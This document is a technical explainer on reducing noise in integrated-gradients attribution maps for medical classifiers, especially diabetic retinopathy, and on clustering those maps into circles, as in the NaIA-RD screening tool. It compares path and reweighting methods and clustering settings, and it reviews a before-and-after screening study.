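Replacing the black baseline with a single noise image achieved about 85% of SmoothTaylor's improvement in the first measure. Beyond that, SmoothTaylor mostly made the map smoother. In the paper, searching for the best noise width for each image then lowered the score on the first measure to 19.55, but the search minimised the same score used to judge the result. The test's 15 by 15 pixel squares are also much larger than a microaneurysm, so the test provides little evidence about maps of early retinopathy.

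### Averaging over networks

Averaging the maps of several networks reduces the differences between training runs but doesn't explain any one network's decision. If a product predicts by averaging the networks' outputs, the averaged map is the exact map of its output, because integrated gradients is linear.

This could apply to leukaemia diagnosis. In *Deep learning for diagnosis of acute promyelocytic leukemia*, Sidhom, Siddarthan and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise a form of the disease that can quickly cause fatal bleeding. Genetic confirmation can take days, whereas a blood smear is available at once. They used microscope images of blood cells from 82 patients for development and from 24 later patients for validation. They trained 100 networks on different random splits of the first group and combined them to make predictions for the second.

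To see what the networks had learned, Sidhom and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the cells with the most decisive predictions. The highlighted pixels lay mainly in the nucleus in promyelocytic leukaemia and in the surrounding cytoplasm in other leukaemias. The researchers suggest that the genetic material is more condensed and central in promyelocytic leukaemia, a difference they had not found in earlier literature. Pixel noise affects a contrast between two large parts of a cell much less than it affects the outline of a small lesion. However, the maps cover only the most clear-cut cells, and the single-cell classifier generalised poorly. When the researchers averaged its predictions over each patient's cells, the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.89 in the first group of patients to 0.74 in the second.

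With 50 steps per network, a full map for an ensemble of 100 networks takes 5,000 gradient evaluations. The noise would fall tenfold if the networks' deviations were independent, but networks trained on mostly the same patients share some of their errors, so the reduction would be smaller.

### Combining methods, and squaring before averaging

Some studies use several attribution methods on the same network. *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies* (Jiménez-Farfán, Constantine-Macias et al., 2026) combined integrated gradients with guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at every ReLU unit on the way back to the pixels. The classifier sorted MRI scans of 364 untreated Parkinson's patients into four groups: apathy, impulse control disorders, both, and neither. A statistical comparison of the maps suggested differences between the groups in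 prefrontal, temporal and cerebellar regions.

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if both respond to the same edges. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from guided backpropagation barely changed when they randomised a network's upper layers. Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues applied an edge filter to every scan before training, so strong values along anatomical boundaries were already likely. They also examined the maps on all the original scans, including those from patients used in training. The two kinds of map also have different units. Rescaling them to a common range makes averaging possible, but the result no longer satisfies completeness.

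Studies that average maps over patients must also decide how to handle the signs of the attributions. Squaring the attributions first prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, but it favours voxels whose attributions vary between patients. Suppose that in a group of ten patients, voxel A has an attribution of +0.3 in five patients and −0.3 in the other five, voxel B has +0.2 in all ten, and voxel C has 1.0 in one patient and zero in the rest. Voxel B has the highest plain average (0.2, against 0 for A and 0.1 for C) but the lowest average after squaring (0.04, against 0.09 for A and 0.10 for C).

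| Voxel | Average | Average of squares |
|---|---|---|
| A, flips sign | 0 | 0.09 |
| B, stable | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| C, one extreme scan | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The stable voxel is the brightest in the ordinary average but the faintest when the values are squared before averaging. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so squaring adds more brightness to voxels whose values vary more. Averaging squares over noisy copies of one image has the same effect.

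Squaring makes sense when a region raises the classifier's score in some patients and lowers it in others, and the only question is whether the classifier uses that region. Separate maps of the average and the variance show this without mixing the two quantities.

### Taking a different path

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the image. For any path γ(α) that begins at a baseline and ends at the image, the attribution of pixel i is

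A_i(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂γ_i × dγ_i/dα dα

Changing the path preserves completeness, because the attributions still add up to the change in output between the path's two ends. But it changes how that total is divided among the pixels.

**Blur IG**, which Xu and colleagues applied to retinopathy, starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and sharpens it step by step. This avoids the black baseline and the dimmed pictures it produces. The software multiplies the gradient by the small change in the picture at each step, then adds up the results. Myana and colleagues found that each step took about six times as long as a step of ordinary integrated gradients, because the software has to blur the whole image again.

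**Guided IG** uses a path chosen to avoid steep gradients. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) describes its aim as minimising the total absolute attribution along the path. In practice, the software changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Its choice at each step depends on the gradients at the previous one, so it cannot compute the steps in parallel. Myana and colleagues found that each step took about 20 times as long as a step of integrated gradients. They also object that a steep gradient may be genuine evidence, which Guided IG avoids along with the noise.

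**IG²** generates both the path and the baseline. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, start from the patient's image and work backwards:

1. Choose a reference image from another class, for example a healthy retina.
2. Record the activations of the network's second-to-last layer for the reference.
3. Change the patient's image in small steps so that its activations move towards those of the reference.
4. Use the final image as the baseline and the intermediate images as the path.
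5. Add up the attributions along the path, multiplying the gradient of the output by the change in each pixel.

Each pixel changes in proportion to the gradient of the distance between the two sets of activations, so it gets a large attribution only if both this gradient and the gradient of the network's output are large. These changes move the path quickly out of the flat region near the image. But Zhuo and Ge acknowledge that the search uses the same optimisation as an adversarial attack, so the baseline may change the network's activations without looking like a healthy retina. The method is also circular in the same way as the VAE baselines.

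In Zhuo and Ge's test on ImageNet, IG² scored 0.81 for how well its attributions coincided with marked objects, compared with 0.54 for integrated gradients. On images of defects in silicon wafers, IG² scored 0.85 and integrated gradients 0.73, while DeepSHAP, an older method based on DeepLIFT, scored 0.86.

### Spectral IG

The newest of these path methods adds the strongest patterns in the image first. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, take the difference between the image and the baseline in each colour channel and apply singular value decomposition. This writes a grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, each made from one column profile u_k and one row profile v_k, with a strength σ_k. The path is

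γ(α) = x′ + Σ φ_k(α) × σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

The factor φ_k rises from 0 to 1 and controls when pattern k enters. It starts to rise at

s_k = (1 − ω) × (1 − σ_k/σ_1)

and reaches 1 at s_k + ω. Kim and colleagues set the overlap ω to 0.4. The strongest pattern then enters between α = 0 and 0.4, a pattern half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the very weakest between 0.6 and 1. With ω = 1, all the patterns enter together and the path is the usual straight line.

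The method took 1.21 seconds per image with 200 steps, compared with 1.05 seconds for integrated gradients. To test it, the researchers inserted pixels in order of attribution, then deleted them in the same order, and subtracted the average class score during deletion from the average during insertion. Higher values are better. The table gives the results for a ResNet18.

| Method | ImageNet | Pets | Flowers |
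|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.379 | 0.177 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.382 | 0.019 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.263 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.521 | 0.253 |

Across three networks and three image collections, Spectral IG had the highest score in seven of nine cases. Its gain over integrated gradients is large, but its gain over Blur IG, a method from 2020, is small. With this network, Blur IG did better on pets and flowers. Spectral IG's clearer advantage over Blur IG is speed. The poor result for IG² on flowers also shows that a method that scores well on one collection may not score well on another.

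Spectral IG assumes that strong patterns carry meaning and weak ones are mostly texture and noise. In early retinopathy, however, the signs of disease are fine details. With a black baseline, the strongest patterns capture the bright disc of the retina, and a microaneurysm contributes mostly to weak patterns near the end of the path. This could help, because the network would then respond to the lesion in an almost complete retina, but it could hurt if the output had already levelled off. Kim and colleagues describe the link between a pattern's strength and its meaning as an empirical one that holds well for natural images, so a developer would have to test it on retinal photographs.

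### IDGI

Reweighting methods keep the path but change how they divide each step's change in output among the pixels. In Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), Yang and colleagues split each step into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. To a first approximation, only the part along the gradient changes the output. The other part still adds positive and negative attributions, which cancel in the total but appear as noise in the map.

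IDGI drops the part at right angles. For each step, the software records the change in output d and the gradient g, and gives pixel i the amount

d × g_i² / Σ g_j²

This works well against spikes from the flat part of the path, because d is close to zero where the output hardly changes, so even a huge gradient contributes almost nothing. In the ripple example, the gradients are 11 and −9, so the two pixels receive 121/202 and 81/202 of the output, or 0.60 and 0.40. This is close to the result of averaging over noisy copies, but it doesn't require the extra copies. In measurements by Myana and colleagues, each step took only about 20% longer than with integrated gradients.

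IDGI loses the sign of each pixel's individual effect. Take F = 3x1 − x2 at the image (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients assigns 3 to the first pixel and −1 to the second. IDGI divides the total of 2 in the ratio 9 to 1, giving 1.8 and 0.2. The second pixel lowers the output but receives a positive attribution, because all the pixels in a step share the sign of d.

IDGI also loses linearity, so subtracting the map for one grade from the map for another no longer gives the map of the difference. The software has to compute that map directly from the difference between the logits. The completeness check no longer detects a poor calculation, because the changes d always add up to F(x) − F(x′), even with a single step. Only doubling the number of steps can reveal the problem.

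Yang and colleagues tested IDGI on 11 ImageNet classifiers. For each classifier, they used the 33,000 to 39,000 photographs it classified correctly. They started with a black image, inserted pixels in order of attribution and used the average class probability as the score. For Inception-v3, adding IDGI raised the score from 0.35 to 0.48 with the straight path, from 0.37 to 0.46 with Guided IG and from 0.31 to 0.45 with Blur IG. IDGI improved the score for every classifier and path tested.

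The evidence on localisation appears contradictory, probably because the studies chose thresholds differently. Yang and colleagues found that IDGI improved the match with marked objects for all 11 networks. Myana and colleagues found that it was the worst method on their main measure of overlap, scoring 0.02 for ResNet101 compared with 0.08 for integrated gradients. Yang and colleagues used either the full ranking of the pixels or the best threshold for each image. Myana and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over fixed thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. IDGI concentrates its attributions in a few extreme pixels, so after rescaling, nearly all the others fall below the lowest threshold. Clipping the top 0.1% of values when displaying the map would recover much of the ranked information.

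### Entropy-Regularized IG

Myana and colleagues designed Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients to soften those spikes. They look for the most even weights that still keep the weighted average of the squared gradients above a set level. The solution is a softmax over the squared gradients:

w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ exp(g_j²/τ)

At each step, pixel i receives w_i times the change in output. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the weights are. A low temperature assigns almost all of the change to the pixels with the steepest gradients, and a high one divides it nearly equally among the pixels. Myana and colleagues recommend τ = 3 after trying values from 0.001 to 1,000. Each step takes about 25% longer than with integrated gradients.

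They compared the method with integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Blur IG, Guided IG and IDGI, using 11 networks on ImageNet and a collection of pet photographs. The average improvements over the next-best method differ enormously by measure:

| Property | Average change over the next-best method |
|---|---|
| Stability when the image changes slightly | About 47 times better |
| Overlap with the marked object | About 24% better |
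| Effect of inserting or removing top-ranked pixels | +0.44% on ImageNet, −0.40% on pets |

The stability figure overstates the new method's advantage, because two of its three measures are in raw units of attribution and shrink when a method spreads the same total thinly over many pixels. The third measure divides by the size of the map, and on it the advantage on ImageNet ranged from 1.4 to 13 times, depending on the network. For one network on the pet photographs, the new method was less stable than integrated gradients on the same measure.

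Flat maps score well even on the third measure, stability. A map that gave every pixel an equal share of the output would be extremely stable, since it would change only when the output did, but it wouldn't show which pixels mattered. In Myana and colleagues' experiments, the noise score kept improving as they raised the temperature, but localisation and pixel-test results got worse beyond an intermediate value. Stability and low noise therefore can't be the basis for choosing the temperature.

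The softmax also gives some weight to pixels that the network ignores. If F = x1 in a two-pixel image, the gradients are 1 and 0. With τ = 3, the second pixel receives 42% of the output, which violates the second part of the sensitivity axiom. IDGI would give it nothing. In a retinal photograph, the black border around the retina would also receive a share. Subtracting the lowest value for display removes this background but breaks completeness.

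The recommended temperature τ depends on the scale of the gradients. If a classifier took pixel values between 0 and 1 instead of between −1 and 1, its gradients would be twice as large and their squares four times as large, so a temperature of 3 would have to become 12 to have the same effect. Switching from a probability to a logit also changes the gradients. A developer of a medical classifier would need to choose τ again using images with marked lesions, then test the choice on other images.

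As with IDGI, all the pixels in a step share one sign. Myana and colleagues tried restoring the sign of each gradient. Overlap with the marked objects rose on all six ImageNet networks, from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25, probably because background pixels flip sign along the path and cancel. But the signed maps were a poorer guide to what changed the prediction. They did worse on every test that inserted or removed pixels, since a background pixel can influence the network even when its contributions cancel.

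### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods with ordinary integrated gradients. The times assume the same number of steps, except for SmoothTaylor, where they compare 200 samples with 50 steps.

| Method | Time | Attributions add up to | Signs kept for each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 noisy copies | 25× | Average output for the copies − F(x′) | Yes |
| SmoothTaylor | 4× | Roughly zero | Unreliable |
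| Average of M networks | M× | Change in the networks' average output | Yes |
| Blur IG | 6× | F(x) − output for the blurred image | Yes |
| Guided IG | 20× | F(x) − F(x′) | Yes |
| IG² | At least 2× | F(x) − output for the generated baseline | Yes |
| Spectral IG | 1.2× | F(x) − F(x′) | Yes |
| IDGI | 1.2× | F(x) − F(x′), at any number of steps | No |
| Entropy-Regularized IG | 1.25× | F(x) − F(x′), at any number of steps | No |

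What to try first depends on the cause of the noise:

- **Too few steps.** Add steps. Every other remedy costs as much or hides the error.
- **A poor baseline.** Change the baseline. Blur IG is an option for small lesions because it replaces the black image and the path together.
- **Spikes from the flat part of the path.** Try IDGI, which removes them at little cost. If the map must distinguish evidence for the grade from evidence against it, use the ordinary attributions from the steep part of the path and report how much of the output they leave out.
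- **Gradients that change with faint noise in the image.** Average over noisy copies. Start with 10 copies at the full number of steps, and add more until two independent averages agree.
- **Differences between training runs.** Average over networks if the product can also use their average for its predictions. Otherwise, report the disagreement, because no change to one network's map can remove it.

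IDGI and Spectral IG take the least computation to try, so they suit projects with limited computing time. Of the two, the case for IDGI on retinal photographs is more direct, because it doesn't depend on fine detail being unimportant. If more computing time is available, averaging over noisy copies is the better default for a diagnostic map, because it keeps the signs of the attributions and the result can be read as the explanation of a slightly smoothed classifier. Averaging takes 25 times as much computation, which matters for a study of 100,000 photographs but much less for a clinic that needs maps only for the patients it refers.

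Entropy-Regularized IG is worth testing when images with marked lesions are available to set the temperature. Without them, readers could easily mistake its smooth background for a sign of a better explanation.

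## Clustering the highlighted pixels of one image

An attribution map of a retinal photograph contains several hundred thousand numbers, but a doctor has time to look at only a few marked regions. Clustering reduces the map to such regions. It doesn't change how the attributions are calculated, but it discards most of them, and deciding which to discard can matter more than the choice of clustering algorithm.

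The procedure usually runs in this order:

1. Decide whether to drop the negative attributions, keep them separately or take absolute values.
2. Clip the extreme values.
3. Set a threshold and keep only the pixels above it.
4. Turn each remaining pixel into a point with a horizontal and a vertical position.
5. Cluster the points.
6. Discard the points that belong to no cluster.
7. Draw a circle or outline around each cluster and place it on the original photograph.

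From step 4 onwards, the software usually uses only the pixels' positions, so a pixel that barely passed the threshold counts as much as the strongest one. It also doesn't use the photograph's colours and edges, unlike methods based on superpixels or normalised cut.

### Signs, clipping and thresholds

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, noticed two kinds of negative attribution. Some negative pixels lie beside positive ones along the same edge and mostly add clutter. Others cover a whole feature that counts against the predicted class. The researchers recommend showing experts both positive and negative attributions first, and hiding the negative ones only if they prove mostly redundant.

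Dropping negative values also inflates the remaining total. In the ripple example, it would credit the two pixels with 5.5 instead of 1. It is safer to cluster positive and negative pixels separately. The two signs largely coincided in the maps of Li and colleagues, so the two sets of clusters would overlap, indicating that neither set should be trusted.

Clipping caps the few extreme values that would otherwise make the rest of a heatmap look dark. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a plain heatmap of a fireboat photograph showed little more than the top 500 pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution magnitude. Covering 80% of the magnitude required around 150,000 of an image's roughly one million pixels. A map has to show pixels 25 times weaker than the strongest one to cover 75% of the positive attribution in the fireboat photograph. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduced that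 ratio to 5.

Whether clipping changes the clusters depends on the type of threshold. With a threshold at 10% of the maximum, a pixel 25 times weaker than the strongest fails before clipping but can pass afterwards, because clipping lowers the maximum. With a percentile threshold, clipping makes no difference if the clipping limit is above the threshold, because the pixels below the limit keep their ranking. A logarithmic scale also preserves the ranking. *Decoding Orbital Angular Momentum in Turbid Tissue-like Scattering Medium* (2025), which classifies images of light beams, uses such a scale and clips at the 99th percentile, but it takes absolute values first, which removes the signs.

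*PADAr* (Lin, Chiu and colleagues, 2022), a system for several retinal diseases, keeps the pixels of a Grad-CAM++ heatmap that are more than one standard deviation above the average. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (Nguezet, Fute and colleagues, 2026) uses an adaptive percentile threshold to turn similar heatmaps into outlines of brain tumours.

A fixed percentile keeps the same number of pixels in every image. The top 0.1% of a 700 by 700 pixel photograph is always 490 pixels, whether the retina has ten haemorrhages or none. A threshold in units of the logit avoids this, since a weak map may have no pixels above it. It also makes the highlighted regions of different patients comparable, but developers have to set it again for each new classifier.

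### DBSCAN, step by step

DBSCAN stands for "density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise". It needs a radius and a minimum number of points, and it works as follows:

1. For each point, count the points within the radius.
2. If the count reaches the minimum, mark the point as a core point.
3. Put core points that lie within the radius of each other into the same cluster, and continue from each new member until no further core point is in reach.
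4. Add any other point within the radius of a core point to that point's cluster, as a border point.
5. Label all remaining points as noise.

The count in step 1 includes the point itself in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning.

NaIA-RD, the Spanish retinopathy tool, uses a distance of 23 pixels and a minimum of 4. Suppose twelve pixels of a 700 by 700 pixel photograph pass the threshold. Six form a small grid, spaced two pixels apart, four lie at the corners of a square with 15-pixel sides, and two are far from everything else.

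| Pixels | Points within 23 pixels, including itself | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six in a grid | 6 for each | One cluster |
| Four corners of the square | 4 for each | One cluster |
| Two isolated pixels | 1 for each | Noise |

DBSCAN therefore finds two clusters and drops the two isolated pixels. The smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 2.2 pixels for the grid and 10.6 pixels for the square.

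The square only just qualifies. Its diagonal is 21.2 pixels, so each corner is within range of the other three. If the sides were 17 pixels, the diagonal would be 24 pixels, each corner would be within range of only two others, and all four pixels would be removed. A program that did not count each pixel as its own neighbor would also remove them.

Core points always end up in the same clusters. A border point within reach of two clusters joins whichever one the program processes first, according to course notes from HTW Dresden, a German university. If the order of the points changes between two runs, the size of a circle can therefore change slightly.

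Developers used DBSCAN on medical images before they applied it to attributions. *Analysis of density based and fuzzy c-means clustering methods* clusters the thresholded pixels of skin photographs to find the border of a possible melanoma. Those pixels fill the lesion densely. Attributions are often scattered thinly over a lesion, so clustering them requires a larger radius or a lower minimum number of points, both of which let in more noise.

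### OPTICS

A single radius suits clusters of similar density. OPTICS, short for "ordering points to identify the clustering structure", examines many radii in one run.

OPTICS first computes each point's core distance, the smallest radius at which it would be a core point. In the example, this is 21.2 pixels for each corner of the square and between 2 and 2.8 pixels for the points of the grid. The reachability distance from a core point to another point is the larger of the core point's core distance and the distance between the two points. OPTICS then starts at any point and repeatedly moves to the unvisited point with the smallest reachability distance, recording that distance each time.

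A plot of these distances, in the order the algorithm visits the points, has valleys where points lie close together. *Data-driven classification of sheared stratified turbulence from experimental shadowgraphs* (2023), a study of turbulent flow, describes how the curve falls steadily as the algorithm enters a dense region. In the example, the grid forms a valley at about 2 pixels, and the square forms a much shallower one at 21.2. Cutting the plot at 23 gives the same two clusters as DBSCAN, and cutting it at 20 leaves only the grid.

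The software can look for steep changes in the curve, which is called xi extraction, instead of cutting at a fixed distance. *ROME* (2024), a method for estimating probability distributions, combines the two because a fixed distance assumes that all clusters are about equally dense, while xi extraction can handle different densities but is more susceptible to noise.

Tuning the settings doesn't guarantee clinically meaningful clusters. *Segmentation of Breast Microcalcifications* (2021) applied OPTICS to calcium specks in mammograms, tried 100 random combinations of settings, and compared the clusters with five types of distribution that radiologists had assigned. The reported homogeneity score was 0.074, where 1 is perfect. Those specks, which a segmentation program had found, should be easier to group than noisy attributions.

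### k-means, mixtures and connected components

k-means divides data into a number of groups, k, that the user chooses in advance. It assigns each item to the nearest group average, recalculates the averages and repeats until nothing changes. Applied to attribution values with k = 2, it separates strong pixels from weak ones wherever they are in the image. It therefore replaces the threshold in step 3 but doesn't find regions.

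k-means can also group positions, but then it assigns every point to a group, including the isolated ones. Put the grid near (202, 201), the square near (407, 407), and the isolated pixels at (600, 250) and (250, 600). With k = 2, both isolated pixels join the square. The circle around this group has a radius of 248 pixels and covers about half of the retina.

Lin and colleagues used a Gaussian mixture, which fits a bell-shaped cloud to each group and likewise has no category for noise. They chose the number of groups with the silhouette coefficient, which compares distances within and between groups. Because this coefficient is defined only for two or more groups, the program would split a single lesion in two unless it handled that case separately.

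Connected components are groups of pixels that touch. Finding them doesn't require choosing a radius, only deciding whether diagonal neighbours count as touching. If they do, the result is the same as DBSCAN with a minimum of 1 and a radius of 1.5 pixels.

| Method | Result for the twelve pixels |
|---|---|
| DBSCAN, radius 23, minimum 4 | Two clusters, two pixels discarded |
| DBSCAN, radius 20, minimum 4 | One cluster, six pixels discarded |
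| k-means on positions, k = 2 | Two clusters, one covering half of the retina |
| Connected components | Twelve regions of one pixel each |

Connected components work well when the highlighted pixels already form solid patches. Integrated gradients typically produces scattered pixels, so density-based clustering is the better choice if the developer can justify the radius within which pixels count as neighbors.

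### Circles, outlines and what ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues got usable connected components by cleaning the map first. An operation called closing fills small holes, and one called opening removes small specks. The software then adds up the attributions in each component, keeps the components with the largest sums and draws their borders. A small, strong region can therefore rank above a large, weak one, which couldn't happen if components were ranked by pixel count.

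Five ophthalmologists evaluated the displays, with two judging each retinal photograph. They graded the photograph, then chose which of two displays of the same attributions better supported their assessment. In the first comparison, with 87 photographs, they preferred the plain heatmap by about two to one over a version clipped at the 95th percentile, with values below the 30th set to zero. The clipped version tended to highlight irrelevant features, while the plain one tended to miss important ones.

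In the second comparison, with 51 photographs, the doctors again preferred outlines to the clipped heatmap by about two to one. In 31 of the 36 cases where they did not prefer the outlines, they complained of missed features. The researchers suspect the cause is the opening step, which may delete small features before the software draws the outlines.

The shape of the mark matters too. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of marking the important pixels for objects detected in everyday photographs, including density clusters and contours. Users clearly preferred convex polygons, the shape a rubber band would take around the pixels. For the four corners in the example, the polygon covers 225 square pixels and the circle about 353. Such preferences concern readability and don't show whether the polygon surrounds the right pixels.

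### How NaIA-RD draws its circles

The University Hospital of Navarre in Spain commissioned NaIA-RD after finding that none of six commercial products met its requirements without significant limitations. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* describes the system's three networks. The first identifies which part of the retina a photograph shows, the second checks whether the photograph is good enough to grade, and the third detects retinopathy that is more than mild. The third takes images of 700 by 700 pixels.

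If that network's answer is positive, the software produces circles in four steps:

1. It runs integrated gradients with 20 Gauss-Legendre steps in Captum.
2. It clusters pixels of the attribution map with scikit-learn's version of OPTICS, using a distance of 23 and a minimum of 4.
3. It returns the centre and radius of each cluster.
4. The hospital's information system stores the circles as annotations in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, and overlays them on the photograph.

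Storing circles as annotations is a sensible choice, because it leaves the photograph itself unaltered and most of it visible.

The developers describe 23 as the maximum distance between two points of a cluster and 4 as the minimum cluster size. The scikit-learn documentation for *OPTICS* defines these settings differently. The 4 is the value of *min_samples*, the number of points a neighbourhood must contain for the point at its centre to be a core point. Minimum cluster size is a separate setting that takes the same value by default. The 23 limits the radius of a neighbourhood, so a chain of points can form a cluster much wider than 23 pixels.

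It is also unclear which distance setting the developers used, and there are three possibilities:

- If they set *max_eps* to 23 and left the rest at its defaults, 23 only limits the search for neighbours, and xi extraction decides where clusters begin and end.
- If they set *eps* to 23 and chose DBSCAN-style extraction, the tool works as in the example with twelve pixels.
- If they set *eps* to 23 but kept the default extraction, the number has no effect, because scikit-learn uses *eps* only for DBSCAN-style extraction.

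The description has a larger gap at step 3 of the general procedure. The developers do not report whether they selected the pixels to cluster by a percentile, a fixed value or some other rule. They also do not report which baseline they used or how they treated negative attributions.

The selection rule could decide whether the circles mean anything. Suppose a map were pure noise, with its highlighted pixels scattered at random over the whole 700 by 700 square. A circle with a radius of 23 covers about 1,660 pixels, which gives the following chances under DBSCAN-style extraction:

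| Share of pixels kept | Highlighted pixels | Average number of others within 23 pixels | Chance that a pixel is a core point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,900 | 16.6 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 490 | 1.7 | 23% |
| 0.01% | 49 | 0.17 | Under 0.1% |

If the software keeps 1% of the pixels, noise merges into one cluster that spans the image. At 0.1%, noise produces more than 100 core points and therefore many small circles. The clustering reliably removes random noise only at 0.01%, but that leaves just 49 pixels to mark all the lesions in the photograph. Developers can run this test on their own tool by shuffling the positions of the highlighted pixels and counting the circles that remain.

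### A lesion of three pixels

DBSCAN discards a real lesion if too few of its pixels pass the threshold. Suppose a tiny haemorrhage has three touching highlighted pixels, with no other highlighted pixel within 23 pixels. Each has a count of 3, which is below the minimum of 4, so none is a core point and DBSCAN removes all three. It would remove them even if their attributions were the largest in the photograph.

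A single haemorrhage can make a photograph referable, so the tool might propose a referral with no circle, or with circles around everything except the haemorrhage. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) shows the same risk for rare cases in an unrelated application. Ten images of an eye in an unusual position formed a cluster when the minimum was 10 or less, but would have counted as noise with any higher minimum.

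Whether the doctor sees the haemorrhage marked can depend on an unrelated noise pixel. If one lies 20 pixels away, all four points reach the minimum and the software draws a circle centred on their average position. The circle has a radius of about 15 pixels and contains mostly healthy tissue.

Lowering the minimum to 3 would keep this lesion but also more noise. It would be better to keep any group whose summed attribution exceeds a set amount, even if it has too few pixels. The software should also flag any positive prediction with no surviving cluster, because a photograph without circles looks like a healthy one.

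### Merged lesions, diffuse disease and image size

The opposite error is a cluster that grows too large. The review *Machine Learning for Biomedical Raman Spectroscopy* (2026), on identifying tissue by the light it scatters, warns that badly chosen settings can make DBSCAN merge distinct structures or break up related ones. With a radius of 23 pixels, two haemorrhages 20 pixels apart will usually merge. A row of 31 highlighted pixels along a blood vessel, each 11 pixels from the next, would form one cluster 330 pixels long. The circle around it would have a radius of 165 pixels, and nearly all the pixels inside it would be unhighlighted.

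Eyes with advanced disease are the most likely to produce such chains, because their lesions are numerous and close together. One circle around much of the retina correctly shows that the disease is widespread, but it doesn't help a doctor find individual lesions. When the evidence is instead spread thinly over a swollen or hazy area, every pixel may fall below the threshold, leaving the area with no circle. A heatmap is the better display in both cases.

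The right radius in pixels also depends on the size of the image. In a 700-pixel photograph, 23 pixels are 3.3% of the width. In a 2,100-pixel version, the equivalent radius would be 69. The minimum would also have to rise from 4 to 36, because a percentile threshold would highlight nine times as many pixels in the same area. In a 224-pixel photograph, a radius of 23 would be a tenth of the width and would merge clearly separate lesions. A wider camera angle has a similar effect, because each lesion covers fewer pixels. Stating the radius as a share of the retina's diameter avoids most of these errors.

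### Lost magnitude and sign

All circles look equally important. In the example with twelve pixels, suppose the attributions in the grid add up to 0.65 and those at the corners of the square add up to 0.05. The square then has one-thirteenth of the grid's total attribution, but its circle has nearly five times the radius.

The circles also don't show how strong the prediction was. NaIA-RD's developers set the limit for a positive answer at a calibrated probability of 0.1, which gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms. A photograph with a 12% probability of referable disease therefore qualifies for circles, as does one with 99%. The tool rescales the score so that the limit appears as 0.5, and 12% becomes 0.51.

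If the software clusters absolute values, a circle may mark evidence against disease. Colouring each circle by the sign of its summed attribution and printing the sum beside it would restore most of the information the circles leave out.

Removing clusters to tidy a map can also delete clues about how the classifier works. In one retinal photograph, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the clipped map highlighted a notch at the edge of the camera's field of view, which is not a sign of disease. They suggest that some cameras may have taken an unusual share of certain cases, so the classifier learned to use the notch as a shortcut. Removing all clusters at the edge would have hidden this.

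### The share of the evidence inside the circles

Thanks to completeness, anyone with the original map can calculate how much of the prediction the circles contain:

share = (sum of the attributions in the clusters) / (F(x) − F(x′))

The sum has to use the original attributions, before clipping. Suppose the logit is 2.0 higher for the photograph than for the baseline, and the attributions in the two clusters sum to 0.65 and 0.05. Together the clusters account for 0.7/2.0 = 35% of the rise in the logit, so the circles leave 65% of it unexplained, which a doctor can't tell by looking at them.

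The missing 65% may be noise, but it may also come from faint lesions below the threshold, the general appearance of the retina or a shortcut. It may also be the net of larger positive and negative attributions that partly cancel. If the pixels outside the clusters hold +3.3 and −2.0, they add up to 1.3, but the total magnitude in the image is 6.0. Clusters with only positive pixels then hold 0.7 of that 6.0, or 12%.

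Cancellation can also push the share above 100%. If the attributions sum to 2.5 inside the clusters and −0.5 outside, the total is 2.0 and the clusters' share is 125%, so the circles omit evidence against the diagnosis. A report should therefore give the share of the total, the share of the magnitude and the amount of negative attribution outside the circles.

A strict threshold keeps the share of attribution magnitude inside the clusters low, however the pixels are clustered. In the fireboat photograph, clusters made from the top 500 pixels could contain at most 7.7% of the magnitude. A single circle around the whole retina would score close to 100%, so the share is informative only together with the area that the circles cover.

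### The before-and-after study of NaIA-RD

In Navarre, general practitioners (GPs) look at the photographs first. They refer suspicious or unreadable ones to an ophthalmologist, who decides whether the patient needs an eye examination in person. Since July 2020, the GPs have seen a proposal from the AI tool NaIA-RD before they assess the photographs. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* compares 19,828 patients screened before GPs had the tool with 22,962 screened afterwards, up to December 2023. The detailed results count screening sessions, so patients, who return every year, can appear more than once.

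The share of sessions that led to an examination in person rose from 3.08% in 2018–2019 to 4.65% in 2022–2023, although the GPs referred 13.3% fewer patients. Their agreement with the tool, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.20 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023. The four GPs differed greatly after the tool's introduction:

| GP | Sessions | Followed proposals to refer | Followed proposals not to refer | Sessions leading to an examination |
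|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 23.4% | 99.9% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 61.2% | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 86.6% | 94.6% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 428 | 29.1% | 98.5% | 6.1% |

An ophthalmologist reviewed 328 sessions in which a GP had rejected a proposal to refer and graded the disease as mild. The ophthalmologist considered 306 (93%) referable. The GPs also referred 180 patients whom the tool would not have referred. The ophthalmologists graded two of these as moderate and one as severe, but a second look at the photographs of the severe case found no sign of disease. The developers calculate that if the tool had done the first round of screening alone, doctors would have viewed less than a quarter as many sets of photographs.

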